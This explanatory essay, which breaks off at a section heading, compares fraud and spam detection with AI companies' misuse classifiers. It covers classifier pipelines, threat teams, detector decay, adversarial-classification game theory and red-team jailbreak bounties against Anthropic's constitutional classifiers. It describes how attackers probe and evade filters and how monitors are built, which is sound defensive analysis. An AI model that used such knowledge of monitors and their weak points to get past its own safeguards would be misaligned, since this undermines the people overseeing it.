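# What fraud detection teaches about screening AI users for malicious intent

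## How fraud detection and AI misuse screening work

Fraud detection means finding the few thefts among a very large number of ordinary transactions. Banks do this for card payments, email providers do something similar for spam, and social networks do it for fake accounts. All of them work against people who change their methods when the old ones stop working. Companies that run AI models now have a comparable job. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, screen users' requests for signs that someone means harm, and they warn, restrict or ban users based on what they find. Their main tool is the misuse classifier, a model that scores a user's messages or an AI's replies for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic compared one such classifier, which looks for questions about nuclear weapons, to an email spam filter.

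Anthropic reported in *System Trust and Reporting* that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on which regions may use Claude, so neither figure is a count of malicious people.

### One card payment through a bank

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of an online textbook, divides the handling of a card payment into five layers. The first is the terminal, where ordinary security checks establish within milliseconds whether the PIN is right, how many times someone has tried it, whether the card is active, and whether the balance and spending limit cover the price. Blocking rules then screen the request. These are if-then statements that investigators write by hand, such as one that denies any internet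 payment to an unsecured website. They use only what the bank knows at the moment of payment, not the cardholder's history. They need to be very precise because they refuse payments without human review.

If the payment triggers no rule, the bank authorises it and the customer leaves with the camera. The bank's system then checks the payment against the cardholder's history, such as their average spending, the number of purchases that day and where the last ones took place. Scoring rules, which investigators also write, turn some of these patterns into a number. A payment less than an hour after another on a different continent might score 0.95. A statistical model trained on past payments with known labels also estimates the probability that this payment is fraudulent. It can combine many details to find patterns that no investigator has thought of, but investigators cannot see how it reaches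 an estimate or correct it by hand. Because the scoring follows authorisation, its main use is to stop the next payment on a stolen card.

A score above a set level, the threshold, raises an alert. An investigator phones the cardholder, asks about the purchase, and labels it "genuine" or "fraudulent". The bank blocks a suspect card at once, and the investigator usually checks its other recent payments. Calls take time, so investigators get through only a few alerts a day, and the Fraud Detection Handbook warns that they may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. Some banks now text cardholders directly about the highest-scoring payments. The bank uses the answers to write new rules and as new training data.

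Most payments never raise an alert. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on using language models to automate fraud investigations, notes that alert systems also pick some payments at random for review, whatever their score. For the rest, the bank waits for the customer to complain. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that this can take days. Some customers rarely check their statements, so some frauds stay in the records as honest purchases. Label delay is the time between an event and reliable knowledge of whether it was malicious.

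### One request through an AI company

Suppose someone pastes server code into ChatGPT and asks whether a flaw in it could let an intruder in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, describes the checks the question must pass.

The first barrier is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse what the company's policy forbids. A separate monitor also scans every conversation, starting with a small, fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, as may well be the case for a question about a software flaw, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to match a reply against a list of threats and block it if it falls in a high-risk category. OpenAI could in principle run the reasoner on everything, but the company acknowledged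 in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that models of this type can be slow and expensive to run, so the small classifier goes first. For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and can pause the text on the user's screen while a further check examines it.

An account that reaches a set level of risk may then go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI can respond by watching the account more closely, asking the user to apply to a programme for vetted professionals, cutting off the riskiest capabilities, or suspending or banning the account. It can also set the model to refuse more for that user than for others, so two people who ask the same question about server flaws may get different answers because of what each has asked before.

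Anthropic's system has similar parts and a few more ways to respond to a flagged request. Its classifiers are versions of Claude, and when one detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, the company can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). With Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic sends flagged requests in certain fields to an older, less capable model and tells the user about the switch. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

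People review cases late in the process, as they do at a bank. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mostly with violence, describes trained reviewers who read a flagged conversation along with its context and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, who may appeal. If the danger to others looks imminent and credible, OpenAI tells the police.

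Both companies also employ threat teams, which investigate organised misuse without waiting for a classifier to flag it. Anthropic's team compares an account's activity with normal use, follows outside reports, and watches hacker forums. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one of the team's cases, a commercial influence operation that used Claude to run more than a hundred fake social media accounts and decide which posts each should like. Investigating by hand is slow. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* put OpenAI's total since 2024 at a little over 40 networks, a tiny number compared with the millions of accounts that automated systems help to remove.

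### Counting hits and mistakes

Banks and AI companies both have to set a threshold for raising alerts, and the usual way to judge where to set it is to count the outcomes. In a made-up example, 20 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent and a detector raises 56 alerts. The share of fraud is realistic. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) used a public set of about 285,000 card payments for an experiment, and roughly 0.17% of them were fraudulent.

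| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Genuine payments | 40 | 9,940 | 9,980 |
| All payments | 56 | 9,944 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are malicious, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. *Recall* is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, here 16 of 56, or about 29%. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, here 40 of 9,980, or 0.4%. A low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision. This detector flags only one honest payment in 250, yet more than two thirds of its alerts are false because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time.

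Lowering the threshold would catch some of the four missed frauds and would also flag more honest payments. AI companies face the same trade. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, put harmful and harmless biology questions to GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the questions that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, which makes a recall of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 4.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, the figures were 66.2% and 1%. So the newer system catches more and also turns away more honest people. (These results include the model's own refusals, so they describe the whole system and not the classifier alone.)

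A company can also improve the detector itself instead of moving its threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses and retrained it. The change cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, and Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. But when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, it acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

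Published figures for AI systems mostly omit precision. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported its misuse monitor's recall on deliberately hard test cases, 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, but not its precision. The nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries with no false positives, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), but the queries were synthetic, and real users' queries are messier. Nobody can calculate real-world precision from tests like these, because it depends on the base rate of misuse among real users, while the testers choose how many harmful questions to include.

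Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence what that base rate is for AI. OpenAI published one hint when it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not break its harassment policy, leaving about 5 in 10,000 that would. But that is the rate of bad replies in one category, and the share of users who mean harm could be quite different.

### Intent, content and outcome

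Those definitions depend on what is "in fact malicious", which is hard to establish. *Intent* is what a person means to do, *content* is what they typed or bought, and *outcome* is what happened afterwards. No detector observes intent. A bank infers it from an outcome, when the cardholder looks at the statement and says the payment was not theirs. Cardholders sometimes forget a purchase or lie, so the inference can be wrong. Still, the bank can phone the cardholder, who usually knows the answer and has every reason to give it. An AI company has nobody like that to ask, because the only person who knows what a request was for is the person under suspicion.

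An AI company screens users by what they write, and honest professionals write much the same content as criminals do. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. Work that can serve good or harmful ends is called dual-use, and Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this similarity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. OpenAI says its human reviewers read flags in context because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

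Context does help screeners recognise misuse. Anthropic's threat team banned one person who had asked Claude for web-scraping scripts and interface improvements, as thousands of programmers do. The rest of the person's activity, which centred on leaked passwords for security cameras, exposed the misuse. But Anthropic did not know whether the person ever got into a camera. Of the four cases in the team's report, the company could describe real-world effects in only one, the influence operation. In the other three, it banned the accounts without confirming that anyone had used Claude's work.

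A "true positive" therefore means less in AI screening than in banking. At a bank, it generally means that a customer denied making the payment, whereas at an AI company it tends to mean that a human or machine reviewer read the text and judged that it broke the policy. A classifier's labels can match the reviewers' perfectly even when both are wrong about the user.

A company can avoid part of this problem by withholding the most dangerous content from everyone, whatever their intent. Even OpenAI's programmes for vetted professionals do not unlock the highest-risk categories of help. A filter for such content only has to recognise the topic. The company still has to judge intent when it wants to help a vaccine maker but refuse a poisoner, and the problem is most serious when it bans someone, because a ban is a judgement about a person.

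### Will misuse classifiers decay?

Fraud specialists have long known that a fixed detector tends to lose accuracy after it goes into use, a problem called decay. This happens partly because of adaptive adversaries, opponents who change their behaviour in response to the detector. The central question in applying banks' experience to AI companies is whether misuse classifiers will decay as fraud and spam detectors did. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, reviewed work on abuse across online platforms and concluded that static classifiers and hand labelling struggle to keep up with changing threats. They treat detection as one stage in a cycle that also includes labelling, appeals and auditing.

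AI misuse differs from card fraud in several ways that could make the analogy fail. Card fraud produces a victim who complains and a measurable loss, but much AI misuse produces neither, at least where the AI company can see it. Someone who loses savings to a scam letter goes to the bank or the police and has no idea which model, if any, helped write it. OpenAI accepts outside reports, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, but someone has to notice the misuse first and connect it with OpenAI. Intent is also harder to infer from the activity itself. Paying with a stolen card is never legitimate, whereas Anthropic describes "a great deal" of advanced AI use as work that would be beneficial from a professional and dangerous from an attacker. Finally, the worst misuse may not be visible in any single request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*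 argues that it can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough.

An AI company sees far more than a bank does. A card payment has only a handful of fields, while a conversation may run to thousands of words in which people explain what they want and why. A detector that reasons from a written policy can also apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it, without waiting for thousands of labelled examples. That might slow the detector's decay a good deal. It doesn't remove the need for labels, though, because OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat its policy-reading model.

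Labels also help show when a model has started to fail. When a bank's model starts to miss fraud, the bank finds out from complaints some weeks later. The owner of a misuse classifier that starts to miss attackers first sees fewer flags, which could also mean that misuse has fallen.

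## Estimating how long a detector lasts: the record from spam and card fraud

Spam and card fraud provide the longest public records of detectors used against people trying to evade them. Researchers have archives of millions of spam messages, so they can run an old filter on newer mail and measure how well a detector works when nobody updates it. Banks rarely share data on individual payments, but their trade bodies and regulators publish yearly fraud losses. Those totals show how well whole institutions did while they kept changing their models, cards and rules, so they can't show how long any one detector stayed effective.

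### The spammer's best reply

In the early 2000s many spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Each word in a new message raises or lowers the message's score by the logarithm of the ratio between those two frequencies, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. These filters worked well at first. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that spammers then learned to pad their messages with innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When the filters adapted, the spammers switched to other tricks.

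Dalvi and colleagues argued that standard machine learning fails here because it assumes that the source of the data doesn't react to the detector. They instead modeled the problem as a game between a defender and a spammer. The defender gains or loses according to four outcomes (spam blocked, spam let through, legitimate mail blocked, legitimate mail let through), and any burden of measuring a signal also counts against it. Measuring the words in an email takes almost no effort. In counter-terrorism, another use the paper mentions, measurement can require large numbers of staff and intrude on millions of innocent people. The spammer gains from each spam that gets through and loses something for each change to a message. This loss partly represents lost sales, since a spammer has no reason to edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. In the game, people who send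 ordinary mail don't change their messages.

The spammer's best reply to a fixed filter depends on those costs. Suppose a spam message scores 6 points above the threshold. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would lower the score by at least 6 points, and makes them if they cost less than the message would earn by getting through. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unchanged. A message far above the threshold is usually too expensive to disguise.

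The defender can then work backwards. For any message *x′* that arrives, the adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of every original spam *x* that a rational spammer would have turned into *x′*:

P_A(*x′* | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over all *x* for which A(*x*) = *x′*

Here A(*x*) is the spammer's best version of *x*, which may be *x* itself. The filter uses this sum in place of the ordinary estimate of how likely a spam message is to be *x′*. This makes it more suspicious of a message that scores just under the old threshold and is padded with words common in legitimate mail. It also becomes less suspicious of a message that the old filter would have blocked but a spammer could easily have disguised, because a spammer would have sent the disguised version instead.

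Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer earned 20 points for each message that got through. In one version of the game, the spammer lost a point for each added word. In another, it lost points based on the number of characters added, and in the third it could only swap words for synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages the filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message.

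| Spammer's move | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds text, paying by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter's recall fell from 80% to zero, and the adjustment fully restored it. The adjusted filter wrongly blocked no legitimate mail except one message in the synonym game, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

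Both the collapse and the recovery are extreme cases, because the spammer knew every weight in the filter, the defender knew the spammer's costs and method, and each side had moved only once. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for several rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. After one retraining, the filter treated the spammer's favourite innocent words as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. After the next, it treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

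### When the spammer has to guess

Real spammers don't have the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an adversary could learn by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The adversary needs only one message that passes and still does its job, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter. For filters that add up points for the presence or absence of each word, Lowd and Meek proved that working out whether a given word matters at all can be computationally intractable. But they also proved that if every change counts equally, the adversary can always find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of tests stays manageable as the filter grows.

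They then built two filters from 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and simulated an adversary who could alter only ordinary English words. When the attack worked, the disguised message typically needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and never more than 50% more. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 25,000 test messages against a naive Bayes filter and 10,000 against the other filter. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it took 261,000 and 119,000. The adversary could not begin the attack in 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% of runs against the other.

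Lowd and Meek thought a spammer who knew the field would need far fewer tries. But their counts suggest that how long a detector lasts depends partly on how many free tries it allows. Someone who needs ten thousand tries has to find a provider that permits that many, or buy enough fake accounts to spread them over. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an adversary learns about a filter is still useful after the filter is retrained.

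Later theorists asked whether these contests settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues had proved that one exists in a special case and left the general question open. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, solved a version in which both sides adapt fully. The attacker chooses an attack, collects its reward whether or not the defender detects it, and incurs a fixed penalty if caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms.

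In Dritsoula and colleagues' solution, the defender has to randomise. If a bank checks every payment over £500, thieves will take £499. If it lowers the limit to £400, they will take £399, and this continues until the false alarms cost more than the fraud and the bank raises the limit again. Choosing unpredictably among several limits stops this cycle. The attacker then does best by imitating ordinary users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that gain the attacker the most. Dritsoula and colleagues also summarise work by Brückner and co-authors, which found conditions under which a single stable solution exists without randomising, if the defender must use a particular type of model.

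An equilibrium would limit how far a detector's performance declines, but losses would continue because the attacker keeps attacking and making money. The model also requires a fixed list of possible attacks, but spammers kept inventing new ones.

### How fast real filters aged

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran the most direct test on real spam, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran each of six releases of SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The releases dated from between 2002 and 2009. SpamAssassin adds up points from several hundred handwritten rules, such as one that catches misspellings of "Viagra". For every release except the newest, the rules introduced in that release matched less and less spam after it came out. The decline could be sharp. The January 2007 release matched more rules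 than any of the other five on more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007.

The figures show which release matched the most rules, and a release can still catch a message when another release matches more. So they don't mean the filter missed 70% of spam in 2007. Some of the fall would also have happened even if no spammer had known about SpamAssassin. Its developers wrote their rules by studying recent spam, so ordinary turnover in spam would have made 2006 the best year for a filter finished in January 2007.

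In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (2009), Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained the same filter on successively older months of one person's mail and tested each version on the latest month. ("Ham" is legitimate mail.) Their measure of error is roughly the chance that the filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam. With fresh training data, the error was 0.02%, or one pair in 5,000. It was 0.2% with data about six months older and 0.1% with data a month older still. The error therefore grew five- to tenfold in about half a year, but it started very low and only reached or somewhat exceeded 0.1%, which Martins da Cruz and Cormack treat as the usual ceiling for a modern filter. These were preliminary runs on a single mailbox.

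Some signals lasted much longer. The rules in the 2002 release of SpamAssassin faded more slowly than those in later releases. The trick of putting illegal characters in the subject line became more common after a 2003 release began to detect it, and declined only after 2008. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old bulk-mail software or still believed in old methods. They also cite an earlier analysis of 2,500 spam messages by Sullivan, who found that most of the variation among them was unrelated to time and concluded that spam evolves slowly.

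The spammers adapted at very different speeds. In a group like that, a filter's average recall can stay high even while the most capable operators get nearly everything through.

### Telling adaptation from ordinary drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a detector's signals and what it has to predict, whether or not anyone intends it. Adaptation is drift that someone causes deliberately. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods built for ordinary drift do not solve the adversarial problem, because they allow the data to change but not in response to the detector. This difference matters when estimating how long a detector will last. The pace of ordinary drift doesn't depend on what the defender does, so past data give some idea of how fast it will be. Adaptation may begin only once the detector starts to cost somebody money, so data from before then won't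 show it.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that ordinary drift, which no spammer had planned, made one of their filters perform worse. In one set of runs, they trained the filter on old legitimate mail and recent spam. They expected it to do better than a filter trained on old mail of both kinds, because its data were fresher on average, but it did worse. The filter had picked up on dates, daylight-saving markers and the version numbers of mail servers, so it was partly sorting new messages from old ones instead of spam from legitimate mail. In another mailbox they studied, the volume of spam dropped abruptly in November 2008 with the shutdown of McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on. This changed the base rate for reasons unrelated to any filter.

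Bank fraud also shifts when customers change their habits. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, fraud losses through internet banking fell from £159.7 million in 2020 to £52.6 million in 2025, while losses through mobile banking apps doubled from £21.6 million to £43.9 million. The report links both changes largely to customers' switch from browsers to phones. A fraud model trained on browser sessions would have lost much of its value over those years even if no criminal had tried to evade it.

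Dalvi and colleagues provide a rough comparison of ordinary drift and deliberate attack. They tested filters trained on the linguistics list on a different collection, which contained spam and emails about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection, whereas a simulated attack had reduced the ordinary filter's recall to zero. The simulated attacker was unrealistically well informed and the collections were small, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for drift to be the bigger worry.

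In real spam, it is hard to tell whether a trick declined because spammers adapted to a particular filter or for some other reason. Guerra and colleagues looked at individual tricks and found that most of those a new filter release could detect became rarer afterwards, as you would expect if spammers were adapting. They credit a June 2004 release with driving out a family of tricks that hid words inside a message's formatting code, but the decline had begun at the end of 2003. Other filters may have started it, or spammers may have stopped using the tricks for unrelated reasons.

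### From words to senders to money

Lowd and Meek trace the use of naive Bayes against spam to a 1998 paper. Spammers began in 2002 to disguise words to defeat such filters, according to research cited by Guerra and colleagues. Filter makers responded to the failure of word counts partly by looking at things that spammers found harder to change. Filters also came to rely on sender reputation, the record of the internet address that sent a message. SpamAssassin consults shared blacklists of such addresses.

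Spammers kept adapting as defenses changed. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) describes how blacklists and a campaign to close badly secured mail servers pushed spammers to botnets (networks of ordinary people's infected computers) and webmail accounts. When defenders began blocking the links inside messages, spammers advertised throwaway web addresses that forwarded visitors to the real shop. Nearly a third of the links the researchers followed redirected at least once.

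Levchenko and colleagues concluded that defenders were working on the wrong part of the business, and looked for the part that spammers would find hardest to replace. Over three months in 2010 they gathered nearly a billion spam-advertised links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They traced who registered the web addresses and who hosted the sites. They also placed more than a hundred orders to see which banks took the money and who shipped the goods.

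Some of these resources were much harder to replace than others. A web address could cost less than a dollar. A thousand infected computers cost about $200 in Western countries and as little as $5 in Asia. A merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, took days or weeks to obtain, and few banks would knowingly handle this kind of trade. Three banks processed the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Over four more months of orders by the researchers, many sellers stayed with the same bank, and most of those that moved went to a bank the study had already identified. Only one new bank appeared, though three pharmacy sellers, including two of the largest, moved to it.

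They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks. A few undercover purchases could update the list of banks faster than the sellers could open new accounts. In terms of Dalvi's game, the defender would stop relying on a signal that the spammer can evade by changing a word and target one that takes a new banking relationship to evade.

The study measured the bottleneck but did not test what would happen if someone put pressure on it. The sellers were concentrated in three banks at a time when, as far as the researchers could tell, the card networks were putting little effective pressure on them. Under more pressure, they might have moved to other banks. The approach also works only where a profit passes through a bottleneck, and spam that spreads malicious software or steals passwords doesn't need a merchant account.

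### Chip cards and the move online

Chips in payment cards are a defence against fraud that has lasted. A thief can copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe and make a working duplicate, but can't easily copy a chip. UK Finance credits chips with a decline in counterfeit card fraud that began in 2008 and continued as other countries adopted them. Losses in 2025 were £4.7 million, slightly more than in 2024 but less than 1% of all card fraud. Criminals now typically use counterfeit British cards in countries that haven't yet adopted chips.

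Fraud on purchases made online, by phone or by post, which needs only the card's details, followed a different course.

| UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchase cases | 1.44m | 3.20m |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| All card fraud cases | 1.82m | 3.78m |
| Share of attempted fraud stopped, by value | 61% | 69% |
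| Losses as a share of card spending | 0.084% | 0.057% |

The figures for fraud stopped are calculated from UK Finance's totals for prevented and actual losses, and they depend on the banks' own estimates of how much fraud they prevented.

Some of the change in the table was surely displacement, in which offenders move to a less protected channel when another is defended. But people also did far more of their shopping online in these years, so remote fraud would have grown even without chip cards. The table also starts long after Britain introduced chips, so it doesn't cover the switch as it happened.

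Banks then tried to protect remote payments too, often by sending the customer a one-time passcode. Criminals responded by talking customers into revealing the codes. The passcodes still did some good, because the average loss per remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled, so total losses barely changed.

European figures look similar. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in December 2025 that strong customer authentication, a legal requirement for two independent proofs that the payer is genuine, still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, while fraud that manipulates the payer is growing. A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that card losses are significantly higher on payments outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement does not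 apply. This is consistent with fraudsters moving to those payments, but losses would also be higher there if those payments had always been riskier.

### Do maintained systems hold?

There is decent evidence that a maintained detection system stays about as effective over time, even though any single detector in it decays. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that the filter's effectiveness had not changed substantially over two years in which both it and spam evolved. McMaster University's *Spam Cycles*, a note to users of the university's email, tells them to expect regular cycles, with more spam as senders learn what the filter looks for and less after an update. The filter therefore works about equally well from year to year but gets worse for a while in every cycle.

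The British card figures are stronger evidence because they cover a decade and measure actual financial losses. Losses fell from about 8.4 pence to 5.7 pence per £100 spent, and banks stopped a growing share of attempted fraud. It is safer to rely on the general direction than on any one year, because UK Finance's series shows the loss rate falling in 2018, when total losses peaked, and jumping in 2019, when they fell. Across Europe, the EBA puts fraud at a stable rate of about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The European Central Bank (ECB) gives a rate of 0.033% for cards and 0.001% for credit transfers in 2024.

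We can't credit that stability to the detectors alone, because banks also issued chip cards and introduced passcodes in the same years. UK Finance's intelligence unit passed 2.8 million stolen card numbers back to the issuers in 2025, and an industry-funded police unit says it prevented £273 million of theft. A bank can also replace the card itself when its models become less accurate. So "maintained" here means much more than retraining a classifier.

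The record also contradicts both halves of the claim in places. Some single detectors hardly decayed. The chip in payment cards has worked for most of two decades without retraining, and a few of SpamAssassin's rules matched more spam after release than before. The difficulty of evading a detector seems to explain part of the difference, since copying a chip is very hard and changing a word is very easy. But difficulty can't explain why illegal characters in subject lines remained a useful signal. Any spammer could have removed them at once, and the signal lasted because enough spammers didn't bother.

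Maintained systems have lost ground where fraud took a form they were not built to detect. In an authorised payment scam, the criminal persuades the customer to send the money, so the device, the password and the person are all genuine. British losses to these scams rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by about a tenth. Banks can now check a payee's name against the account number and warn the customer during the payment, and scams that divert a payment meant for somebody else have fallen from over half of authorised scam losses to just under a quarter. Losses to scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal, for a fake investment or as a fake romantic partner, rose 35% in a year to £437 million in 2025. Some of these scams began long before 2025, since victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what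 has happened.

The card figures exclude scam losses, so a bank could truthfully report a falling rate of card fraud while its customers lost more money in total. Total recorded fraud in Britain rose from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025. In Europe it rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion in a single year, although the rate per euro stayed level. Comparable British figures for authorised scams begin only in 2020, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement in card fraud since 2016 was offset by scams in which customers made the bank transfers themselves.

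## Estimating how long an AI misuse classifier lasts

Researchers have twelve years of archived attacks on spam filters, but nobody has a comparable record for a misuse classifier. The best-documented classifiers date from 2025, and their owners replace them every few months. Most of the evidence comes from people Anthropic paid to attack its systems. A little more comes from an independent comparison of detectors and from some 2026 events with known dates.

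### Training a classifier from written rules

A bank trains its fraud model on payments that customers have reported, but an AI company that wants to block help with chemical weapons has few real requests to learn from. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic compensates for this shortage. Its staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. The chemical weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed.

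A language model without safety training then writes requests covering every category, with harmful and harmless replies to each. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and inserts them into known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. Another model generates new attacks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on all of this and a large pool of harmless text. The first reads the user's request. The second reads the reply as the main model writes it, and after each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

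To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 took part actively, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The attackers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The most successful person got six answers that matched an unprotected model's detail, counting all their reports together. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so no company could have used it.

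A later version, built to be usable, covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% when it relied on its training alone. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Encouragingly, the training data didn't include some of the kinds of jailbreak tested, but Anthropic's researchers assembled the jailbreaks and nobody attacked this version for money. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, refusals made up about 1.74% of traffic.

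### The 2026 design

Further testing found attacks that got past the 2025 design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the request that led to it, because a reply can look harmless on its own. The exchange classifier was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to reduce the cost.

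They found most of them by screening in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the main model has already computed while writing. If *a* stands for those numbers, the probe's score is *w·a* + *b*, where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. This takes almost no computing power. During training the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not condemn a whole reply. When the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a small version of Claude trained as a classifier reads the exchange as well. The final score combines the two:

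*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

This pair did better than two ordinary classifiers together, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 usable version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team effort | about 4,720 hours | automated tests only | about 1,736 hours |
| Most serious attacks | nine reports answered 7 to 9 of 10 questions in half detail | under 5% of jailbreaks succeeded | one attack answered 6 or 7 of 8 questions in half detail |
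| Ordinary traffic refused | about 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | higher than the usable version's | 23.7% added | 3.5% of what the previous design's classifiers cost |

The new design uses far less compute, but its other gains are less certain. When Cunningham and colleagues retrained the 2025 design and reset its thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new architecture explains little of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% also counts every flag, right or wrong. If fewer than one exchange in 4,000 genuinely seeks such help, most of the flags are mistakes.

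Attackers found 13 serious holes in the 2025 design over 695,000 attempts, and one in the 2026 system over 198,000. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 holes on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none by luck alone. The new system is probably stronger, but one hole is very little evidence to judge by.

None of these figures measures decay. Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, then later found four that worked on the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours each. But the 2025 design used a far looser threshold and the questions had changed, so these results don't establish decay. A proper test would freeze one classifier and run it on attacks collected over the following months, as Guerra and colleagues did with old releases of SpamAssassin.

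### General models against specialised detectors

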